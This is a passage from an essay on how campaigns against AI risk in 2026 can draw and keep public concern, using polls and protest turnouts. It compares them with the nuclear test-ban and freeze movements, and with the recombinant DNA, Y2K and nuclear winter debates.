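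Other governments followed in 2026. The lower house of the French parliament voted in January to ban social media for under-15s, and Indonesia began restricting accounts for under-16s in March. In the United States, juries acted before Congress. On 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its services were for children. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their products since early childhood. It awarded her a total of $6 million. Her lawyers had argued that features such as endless scrolling were product defects, which helped them avoid the laws that shield websites from liability for what users post.

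In the thirty years between Exon's binder and these verdicts, campaigners came to have named victims, internal documents and a legal theory that a jury could apply. AI companies already face similar lawsuits over teenagers' use of chatbots, but there is no plaintiff for the danger of losing control of AI.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Public unease about AI in the United States shows up in surveys that word the question differently. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys, all of which chose their respondents at random instead of letting people sign up. More people were negative than positive in every survey, though the wording affected the results. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one, including 37% in a survey by the Pew Research Center. Strong opinions were mostly negative,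 with 17% telling Ipsos that AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% that it was "extremely good".

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found the same mood in late September, just after the warnings from inside the AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults polled held that view, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

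The United States is unusual in its fear of AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. An international campaign that assumes everyone shares American fears will misjudge most of its audience.

American concern also had to compete with other issues in an election year. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, found that economic issues had also dominated Pew's list of national problems in the spring. AI is still far from the top of the public's concerns. Only 1% of respondents gave Gallup a technology answer in September, compared with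 the 64% who named war in 1959.

The AP-NORC results suggest why even a worried voter may not vote on the issue. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but this disapproval did not turn into trust in the Democrats. Keeping AI under human control looks like what political scientists call a "valence issue", where nearly everyone wants the same result and candidates compete only over who can deliver it. Broad agreement on that goal makes the poll numbers high, but it also gives voters little reason to choose one candidate over another.

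This could change. Trump opposed a slowdown in September and most Democratic leaders now promise AI laws, so voters may come to see a difference between the parties. Republican support would probably fall as a result. Another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

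### Small crowds

Protests also show how much people care, because marching takes more effort than answering a poll. Pause AI UK's first demonstration, in 2023, had two people, and the group has grown since. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported in mid-September that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days of Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. Far fewer people have joined street protests.

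Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September, at the height of the alarm. A national walkout followed on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students took part at one campus near New York City. If those sites were typical, the whole walkout drew a few thousand people at most.

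The larger events came later. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, which the group called its largest so far. On 5 December hundreds of people marched through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, also puts the turnout in the hundreds.

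| Date | Protest | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1962 | 44 marches against nuclear weapons in 13 countries | About 200,000 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | National walkout, 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI; dozens at one New York campus |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 |
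| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

The nuclear figure comes from *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013), which also reports that half a million people marched in 20 countries in 1964. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI groups. By 1962 the campaign against the bomb had been growing for eight years, and there had just been a crisis over Berlin. Most people had first heard AI researchers predict human extinction a few weeks before the October walkout. But AI groups cannot yet tell a senator that the 64% in the polls will turn up at protests or anywhere else.

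### Joining campaigns on jobs, data centres and children

Campaigners can draw bigger crowds by joining people who already have a grievance. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched in August, tried this with the October walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners that include a nurses' union, the climate campaign group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. The slogan is a promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for the profits of AI companies. Pull The Plug took a similar approach to the London march. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to march in climate, trade union, student and other blocs, and listed surveillance, copyright and the environment among its complaints without mentioning extinction.

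The partners bring members, money and experience, but the turnout so far doesn't show that a broad coalition draws bigger crowds. About two dozen people came to each of two protests in San Francisco, one in September about the AI race and one in October about a wide range of issues. The October rally was one of many held that day, a working day, so the comparison shows very little. On signs outside OpenAI's office, protesters complained that nobody had elected the technology companies and that data centres use too much water. A legislator who saw the signs could reasonably have thought that the protesters wanted rules on water use.

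Protecting jobs is the least partisan of the available causes. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers from AI, and similar shares also wanted human control. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Unions can offer AI groups disciplined members and practised lobbyists. But a union's first duty is to its members, and it can get what they need without making AI safer. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters ended a strike of nearly five months with a contract that limited how studios could use AI to write scripts. The contract was a victory for the writers, but it had no effect on how fast anyone developed more powerful systems.

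Like the Harvard laboratory, data centres (warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models) have specific locations. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that 48% of Americans strongly oppose building one in their local area, and that seven in ten oppose it overall. A majority that large must include many Republicans. Residents can also act effectively by pressing their county board to refuse a permit. Unlike rules about scriptwriting, enough refusals could slow AI down, because companies need these buildings to train bigger models.

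People who live near data centres object mostly to noise, water use and electricity bills. A developer can meet those objections with better cooling or by moving to another county, much as governments met the objection to fallout by testing nuclear weapons underground. An AI group that campaigns mainly on environmental damage also takes on an issue whose priority Labow found Democrats and Republicans disagreed about.

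Appeals to protect children draw the widest support, and in 2025 they helped AI safety groups win an important vote. Republican leaders in Congress wanted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Child protection groups, state officials of both parties, musicians and people worried about catastrophic risks opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise that shortened it, then abandoned the compromise because she thought it would still leave children unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

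A coalition like that is fairly easy to join, because its members only have to reject the same clause and can keep their own reasons. Passing a law is harder. In October 2025 California required companies that offer companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to respond properly when users talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. A company can obey this law while training a far more capable model. If Congress offers a similar law in 2027, parents' groups will have good reason to accept it. But it would do nothing about the danger that AI safety groups marched with them to prevent, so those groups will have to decide whether to oppose a bill that protects children.

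## Keeping urgency after a first success

On 24 September 1963 the US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and many Americans took it as the first step towards getting rid of nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, which had campaigned against testing, usually drew hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. Most groups that had fought for the treaty went through some demobilisation, meaning the loss of members, activity and attention after a movement's peak.

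Boyer tried to explain why this happened and why it lasted until the late 1970s. The share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965, and the subject soon dropped off the list. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. Magazines printed far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. But people were still afraid. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many assumed a nuclear war had begun.

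The arms race had not slowed either. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the increase, because the earlier period included a testing moratorium of nearly three years, but the treaty clearly did not stop weapons development. By the early 1970s one American missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

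### Boyer's explanation

Boyer first points to the appearance of progress. By 1975, 106 countries had signed the test ban and 99 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the superpowers had agreed to limit missile defences. Each agreement made it seem that somebody was dealing with the problem. Boyer accepts that people were partly right to relax, because relations with the Soviet Union had improved and war had become less likely, even though the arsenals were growing.

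The danger also became less immediate. Fallout no longer turned up in milk, the government stopped urging people to build shelters, and the weapons sat in silos and submarines where television crews couldn't film them. Novelists and film-makers turned to other subjects.

Meanwhile, officials were promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s, promised cheap electricity, medical breakthroughs and power stations in parkland. His speech "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" answered no without mentioning weapons. Boyer thinks that positive images of nuclear power displaced frightening ones, though his evidence is speeches and magazine articles, not surveys of what people believed.

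Nuclear strategy discouraged public opposition in two ways. It had become a specialty full of acronyms, practised by a few experts with access to secrets, so ordinary citizens felt unqualified to object. Its central idea, deterrence theory, was also comforting. Anyone who believes that the certainty of retaliation prevents an attack can credit thousands of warheads with preventing war, and so see no urgent need for disarmament.

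Finally, activists turned to other causes. The Vietnam War was killing people every day, while nuclear war was only a possibility. When SANE's board met in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item 9 on a long agenda devoted mostly to Vietnam. Board members agreed that disarmament still mattered but that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. SANE's leaders then quarrelled over how closely to work with radicals, several resigned, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

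Younger activists were less interested in the arms race to begin with. Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical student group, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods, where they found that residents cared much more about rubbish collection. In its 1963 manifesto, the group also assumed that the Kennedy administration was rational enough to avoid a nuclear war, though it distrusted the administration on almost everything else.

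Boyer finds two popular alternative explanations insufficient. One is psychic numbing, the suppression of fear that Lifton described. The other is the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors, which had the money and media outlets to shape opinion. Both may have contributed, but both were also present in the 1950s, when the movement was growing. Because they stayed roughly constant, they can't explain why activism rose, collapsed and rose again.

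Boyer doesn't rank the causes he gives for the decline in public concern, but only the treaty, the thaw with the Soviet Union and the end of visible tests came early enough to have started it. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing in January 1964 that the public had turned to other things. The big escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, nuclear power gained momentum in the mid-1960s, and the US defense secretary gave deterrence theory its best-known public defence in 1967. These later developments help to explain why the decline lasted fifteen years.

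### Does the public get bored, or reassured?

The economist Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public attention to most domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups are worried. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident they can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid an unpleasant subject and others get bored, usually as a newer issue emerges. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

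Meyer thinks that movements against nuclear weapons fade when political institutions appear able to manage the danger, even if they haven't solved the problem, because protest no longer seems worth the effort. In his view, explanations based on fatigue or inevitable cycles leave out this effect of what governments do. A movement builds a broad coalition around a simple demand, and a government can break up the coalition by making that demand seem less urgent. Officials who give activists part of what they want therefore make it harder for them to ask for the rest.

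Downs would expect interest to fade once people saw what solving the problem would require of them, even if the government did nothing. Meyer would expect interest to last until officials responded, and to return if policy got worse. The events of 1963 fit Meyer better. The test ban required no sacrifice from ordinary Americans, and attention collapsed within months of a visible government response. Even the student radicals thought that officials had this one danger under control.

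### The nuclear freeze

Relations between the superpowers broke down again at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on a new arms control treaty, and the United States planned a large new missile called the MX. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, published a four-page proposal that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* quotes her explanation of why it caught on. Forsberg wanted to combine education about the danger with a concrete first step, so that people would have "something to work for". The scientists who frightened radio audiences in 1946 had not offered them a comparable step.

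The idea of a freeze appealed well beyond the left. In November 1980, on the day Ronald Reagan was elected president, voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze in 30 of the 33 communities that he won, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people filled Central Park in New York to support it, in the largest demonstration the country had seen. That autumn eight of the nine states that held referendums approved a freeze. California did so by 52% to 48%, and only Arizona voted against. Kemper also counts resolutions by 12 state legislatures, 275 city governments and 446 New England town meetings.

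The demand for a freeze grew weaker in Congress. Forsberg had asked for an immediate halt, but Senator Edward Kennedy's version asked the two governments to decide "when and how" to have one. The House of Representatives debated a resolution for more than forty hours and weakened it further with amendments. In May 1983, 278 members voted for the nonbinding resolution. That same month, the House also voted to release $625 million for the MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze later that year.

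The best support for Meyer's theory is in the White House memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982 one official, Red Cavaney, warned that the campaign was growing quickly and advised against mocking its supporters, whose beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another, James Cicconi, thought the administration could not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the language of a freeze. That month Reagan declared that his "heart and soul" were in sympathy with people who talked about the horrors of nuclear war. In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, promising safety from missiles without an arms agreement. Officials and their allies had already discussed missile defence as an answer to the campaign.

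By 1984 Reagan had stopped talking about the "evil empire" and was imagining a friendly conversation between a Soviet couple and an American one. In January 1985 he said his goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Some historians think he had always privately hated the weapons. Maar replies that this ignores the political pressure on him. The memos show that his staff felt that pressure, but we can't tell from them what Reagan would have said without it.

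The campaign was fading by then. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone aboard, and that made it harder to argue that Moscow could be trusted to keep an agreement. The campaign's political arm worked to defeat Reagan in 1984, but he won 49 states. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE.

During this decline, on 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a vivid depiction of nuclear war, to about 100 million people. Reagan had watched it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His staff drew up 26 possible responses and decided not to dispute how horrific a nuclear war would be. David Gergen, his communications director, proposed asking how the country could prevent such a war and answering that people should support Reagan's policies of deterrence and arms reduction. Secretary of State George Shultz made that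 case on air straight after the film, so viewers who wanted to know what to do about their fear heard from the government first.

The film doesn't seem to have made people more afraid, perhaps because they were already frightened. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged dozens of poll questions and found that the share of people who thought a nuclear war was likely or inevitable peaked at about 40% in 1982, a year before the broadcast. It was about 39% in 1983 and 22.5% in 1991. The questions differed in wording and time frame, so the small drop from 1982 to 1983 means little. The evidence on worry is better because pollsters repeated the same question. The share of respondents who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in September, just after the Soviet attack on the airliner, and was 60% in December, after the film. In the December survey,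 18% named nuclear war as the country's top concern, while 52% named an economic one.

These figures fit poorly with Downs's account. The freeze campaign was losing ground in 1983 and 1984, but people were not getting bored with the danger, and almost eight in ten still worried about it at least a little in November 1985. They were still concerned but had become harder to mobilise. Trying not to think about nuclear war did not prevent mobilisation either. In March 1982, three months before the Central Park march, 49% of Americans told pollsters that they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds.

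Meyer's explanation works better, but not perfectly. Activists also lost heart, one of the reactions Downs describes, because winning had changed so little. The House, for example, endorsed a freeze and then funded the MX. But the movement's decline did not make it a failure. In December 1987, when few people were still marching, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their medium-range missiles. Kemper argues that the campaign, along with diplomacy and the opposition in Congress, helped make the agreement politically possible.

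### Who keeps going in the quiet years

Forsberg could draw on existing organisations. The groups that printed and distributed her proposal included the American Friends Service Committee and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, two religious peace organisations that dated from the First World War. Their members had other reasons to belong, so both had survived the years when public concern was low.

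The Vietnam War had weakened the earlier disarmament movement, but anti-war activism also helped the later one. Clergy and Laity Concerned, another of the proposal's backers, had started as an anti-war group. Randall Kehler, who organised the Massachusetts vote, had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft. SANE's shift to Vietnam was bad for disarmament in 1966, but closing down would probably have been worse. Working on Vietnam kept SANE alive, and in August 1981 it gathered more than two dozen organisations behind a letter against the neutron bomb.

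Other groups lasted because their work recurred on a schedule. The Council for a Livable World, which Leo Szilard founded in 1962, raises money for Senate candidates who favour arms control, so it has a specific request for its supporters every two years. Meyer points out that a group built around a few leaders can react quickly but has trouble involving people locally, while a large one with staff and offices finds it harder to change its methods.

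### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known attempt to keep a danger in view is the Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she thought that setting looked good. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the Clock to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test. It was moved back to 17 minutes in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. A board of experts now sets it each year in consultation with sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. Since 27 January 2026 it has stood at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been to midnight (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*, 2026).

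The Doomsday Clock gives journalists a reason to write about nuclear weapons every January, even when nothing has happened. In CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), for example, the physicist Daniel Holz explained that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was about to expire. Few organisations can get such coverage for a treaty's expiry.

Critics object that the Doomsday Clock's setting doesn't measure anything specific. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called the Clock a stunt, noting that it was further from midnight in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis occurred, than in 2007, a much calmer year. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* replies that the Clock reflects long-term trends and that the crisis was over before anyone could reset it. This is a fair defence, but it means that people can't use the Clock to decide when to act.

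The Doomsday Clock now also reflects several dangers at once. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) discusses AI as one threat among many, so someone who sees only the time can't tell whether the hand moved because of AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. The Clock's distance from midnight is also now measured in seconds rather than minutes, which leaves the board little room to signal a sharp increase in danger without announcing midnight.

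The Clock contributed a little to the complacency that its creators feared. In October 1963 the *Bulletin* moved the hand back from seven minutes to midnight to twelve because of the test ban. Three months later Rabinowitch complained that Americans had stopped paying attention. He had good reason to welcome the treaty, but a dial that only moves forwards or back cannot show that one danger has shrunk while weapons development continues.

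### When the largest funder leaves

Organisations also need money in years when public concern is low. Kemper lists the MacArthur Foundation among the institutions that supported arms control research in the 1980s. It later became the largest private funder of work on nuclear dangers, providing an estimated third to half of all foundation money in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave, after an outside review found no clear route to its programme's main goal of reducing the world's supply of material for making bombs. The foundation offered a final round of funding of about $30 million, to run until 2023.

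The foundation's exit was badly timed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its president's threats made nuclear war a common fear again just as experts who had spent years studying it were looking for new funding. Newer donors replaced some of the money. The foundation understandably wanted to spend on problems where it could see results. But when nuclear safety work succeeds, nothing happens, so a donor who insists on visible progress will tend to leave during the quiet years, when other money is hardest to find.

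AI safety groups, which also rely on a few large donors, have a similar weakness. An organisation can protect itself by limiting how much it takes from any one source and by saving while alarm is high and donations are easier to raise. Saving is hard to justify to supporters who believe that a catastrophe may be a few years away, but a group that spends everything on this year's campaign will have no savings if it needs to run another.

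### Bodies with standing duties

A government body can keep working after the public has lost interest, because its legal duties remain. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested how far this happens in the United States. They collected 2,071 instances from 1933 to 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by subject. Most subjects had a clear peak decade. In the five subjects where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. Agencies also tended to replace one another instead of disappearing.

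So attention seems to have effects that outlast it, though their measure counts a reorganisation whether or not it led to useful work. The United States created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, and its staff kept the subject under discussion inside government for decades. But having professionals in charge of arms control also reassured the public, which Meyer thinks helped to protect the arms race from protest.

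The review system created by the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 has outlasted the panic that led to it. Institutions that receive NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee to review it, now with at least five members, including two from outside the institution. These committees still meet half a century later, though most people have never heard of them.

These committees don't always do the job well. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory accident, and the university failed to tell federal authorities as the law required. The case came out the following year because the Sunshine Project, a tiny watchdog group, kept asking for records. Officials then suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens. The committees have lasted because research grants depend on them, but nobody was required to fund the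 Sunshine Project, which ran out of money and closed in 2008.

Computer emergency response teams stay active more easily because they have attacks to deal with every day. Their international forum has grown to several hundred teams. But they too can depend on a single funder. In April 2025, the shared catalogue of software flaws that defenders around the world use was within a day of losing its US government contract when officials extended it. Years of steady work had made the catalogue indispensable to specialists, but it was still not well known enough for a politician to protect it.

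A biosafety committee, paired with an outside watchdog that has secure funding, is probably the best of these models for a danger like loss of control over AI. A response team is less suitable because it learns from frequent incidents, and the worst AI incidents may come with few warnings. The internal teams and board committees that AI companies accepted in September's White House accord somewhat resemble biosafety committees, but no grant or licence depends on them, so a company could stop listening to its committee and lose only some goodwill.

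### Could AI have its own 1963?

The 1963 treaty was an achievement, but it removed the most visible harm and left the most dangerous activity alone. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law that makes companies test their models before release. If the law applied only at release, companies could still use new models internally, including to build the next ones, out of public view, just as the treaty let countries keep testing bombs underground. Voters would hear that the government now tests AI, and most would reasonably assume that it tests all of it. Amodei's proposal covers internal use, but negotiators could easily trade that part away.

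The White House accord is closer to Reagan's change of language, because it uses the language of safety without binding anyone. It does not seem to have made campaigners stop so far, since PauseAI held its largest rally more than seven weeks after the signing. The incoming Democratic Congress's promises may do more to reduce urgency, because people who worry about AI can now reassure themselves that a law is coming. A "Manchester Compact" with many signatures could have the same effect internationally.

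Boyer's other causes of fading concern also apply to AI. Seaborg could only promise great benefits from peaceful nuclear energy, whereas people already use AI every day and would miss it. Debates about safety tests are becoming as technical as those about nuclear strategy were. Groups that campaign alongside unions and parents may find that loss of control falls far down the agenda, as nuclear weapons did at SANE.

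Gallup's usual question would be a poor way to detect a loss of urgency about AI, because AI barely registers in it to begin with, whereas concern about war had a long way to fall after 1959. A group would have to track other measures, starting before its first success to have a baseline. The warning levels below are rough guesses that each group should adjust to its own history.

| Sign | How to measure it | Nuclear precedent | When to worry |
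|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters stop coming back | Share of people who attended, donated or wrote to a legislator in one quarter and did something again in the next | 25 delegates at the Student Peace Union's last convention | It falls by a third within six months of a law or agreement |
| People feel reassured | Ask the same people, in the same words, whether the government has the dangers of AI under control | Euphoria over the 1963 treaty | It rises ten points although no new rule covers the strongest models |
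| The group drifts | Share of staff hours and board discussion spent on its main danger | Disarmament at item 9 of SANE's agenda | It stays below a minimum that the board set in advance |
| Legislators move on | Hearings and committee votes on whatever the first law left out | Little public interest in missile defence by 1967 | There are none for a year |
| Activity shifts outside the rule | Number of powerful models that companies use internally without outside tests, and for how long | More nuclear tests after the treaty, all of them underground | Either number rises after the law takes effect |
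| Money narrows | Share of income from the largest donor, and months of spending in reserve | MacArthur's departure | One donor gives over a third, or reserves fall below a year |

Activity that the rule doesn't cover is the most important sign and the hardest to measure, because the companies hold the information. Campaigners would have to push for the first law to require disclosure of internal use, while they still have the public's attention. They can track the other signs with only a spreadsheet and some money for polling.

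Noticing a decline in concern early is of little use without a plan to respond. Rabinowitch noticed one within four months, but it continued for more than a decade. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty stated in its preamble that they wanted to end all nuclear tests permanently, but they set no date. Governments did not open a complete ban for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force. A group that expects to win an AI testing law in 2027 could ask for a clause that makes the law expire after a few years, or one that requires Congress to vote by a fixed date on extending it to internal use. Either clause would bring the subject back even without an accident. The fixed vote looks safer, because a less worried Congress might let an expiring law lapse.

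Some declines in urgency are justified. Nuclear war became less likely after 1963, so people had some reason to worry less about it. If fewer people come to an AI safety group's meetings while companies are also deploying fewer untested models, the group may have succeeded, and its members could reasonably spend their time on something else.

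## When events test a warning

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it have to explain why. The danger may never have been real, precautions may have averted it, or it may not have arrived yet. All three cases look the same to someone who sees only that nothing went wrong. A warning counts as a false alarm only if later evidence shows that the danger was absent or far smaller than claimed.

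| Outcome | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The danger was never real | People who took no precautions came to no harm, or experiments show that the feared process doesn't work |
| People averted it | Unprotected people or machines did come to harm, or inspectors found and repaired faults that would have caused it |
| It has not arrived yet | The conditions that the warning described have not occurred, and nobody has ruled out the process |

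### Recombinant DNA after 1976

Biologists learned fairly quickly that their experiments were safer than they had feared. In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Most concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that could spread, because after decades in laboratories the strain could hardly survive in a human gut. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then ran an experiment much like the one that had worried Robert Pollack in 1971. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Critics pointed out that a few mice did catch the virus when researchers injected them with some forms of the joined DNA, though even those forms were far less infectious than the virus itself.

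The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times after that. This was a useful test, because if the precautions had been preventing accidents, accidents should have increased once laboratories dropped them, but they did not. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed, so laboratories had been less well protected than expected and still came to no harm. After Asilomar, biologists also discovered that genes often move between species in nature.

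The danger was therefore almost non-existent, but scientists still disagree about whether Berg and his colleagues should have known that. Grace points out that the critics may mean either that biologists reasoned badly from what they knew in 1975 or that they should have found out more by then. She also notes that people can reasonably call for caution without thinking harm is likely, if the harm would be bad enough. That is a fair defence of the moratorium, though anyone who thought in 1975 that the risk was tiny made a better prediction.

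It is less clear that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes stomach aches, the rules prevent half the suffering, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month.

### The year 2000 problem

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. Later programmers kept doing this, so by the 1990s many programs would have read 2000 as 1900, or calculated that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. This became known as the Y2K problem. In February 1999 a special committee of the US Senate called it a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

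Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, $8.5 billion of it by the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending worldwide at $200 billion.

Some faults got through anyway. The Senate committee lists late Medicare payments, credit card companies that charged customers twice, trouble with emergency telephone lines and a spy satellite system that worked poorly for a time. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome. Earlier failures had also shown that the danger to ordinary business software was real. In the mid-1990s, the cash registers of a Michigan grocery shop crashed whenever a customer paid with a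 card that expired in 2000.

But countries that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's index of spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Critics concluded that most of the money had been wasted.

The centre replied that the late starters had benefited from everyone else's work. Repairing a line of business software cost $1 or $2 in 1996, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents, because programmers wrote tools that did most of the job automatically. Early starters had also found which power stations and telephone exchanges had a problem, so nobody else needed to search all of theirs. Some countries turned their clocks back. Others hid their faults. Officially, 32 governments reported no incidents,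 although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. So the comparison is good evidence that many organisations could have started later and paid less, but not that they could have done nothing.

The warning about blackouts does look like a false alarm. It rested largely on fears that embedded chips, the small processors inside industrial equipment, would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%.

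By then the better-informed people had changed their forecasts. From September 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few serious disruptions and no nuclear accidents. Peter de Jager, the Canadian consultant whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" had done most to start the alarm, also said before the date that the worst had been avoided. But the news had carried frightening predictions for years and the corrections for only months. Programmers had made the repairs out of sight, so the public saw loud warnings, a huge bill and then a night when little went wrong. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary, but few people would expect its members, or the officials who ran the repairs, to say otherwise. Organisations could have run unrepaired copies of their programs on isolated machines and published what went wrong. This evidence would have cost very little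 and been much harder to dismiss.

### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, that a nuclear war could freeze the survivors. The scientific paper, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, appeared in *Science* almost two months later. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer, for weeks or months. Their computer model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no oceans to supply warmth, no winds and no seasons.

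Models that included these things gave milder results. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that summer temperatures might fall by about 10 to 15°C, which they thought was closer to a nuclear autumn than a nuclear winter. They considered the most apocalyptic version extremely unlikely. That much cooling would still ruin harvests and could starve more people than the bombs killed, but many readers remembered only that the scientists had backed down.

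Research resumed about twenty years later with better climate models. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues, none of them from the original team, found that smoke from a full-scale war would rise higher and stay up for years, cooling the planet by 7 or 8°C on average. In 2018 a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than Robock's side assumed. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would go. Nuclear winter has not happened, and the dispute may never be settled, because only a nuclear war would provide a decisive test.

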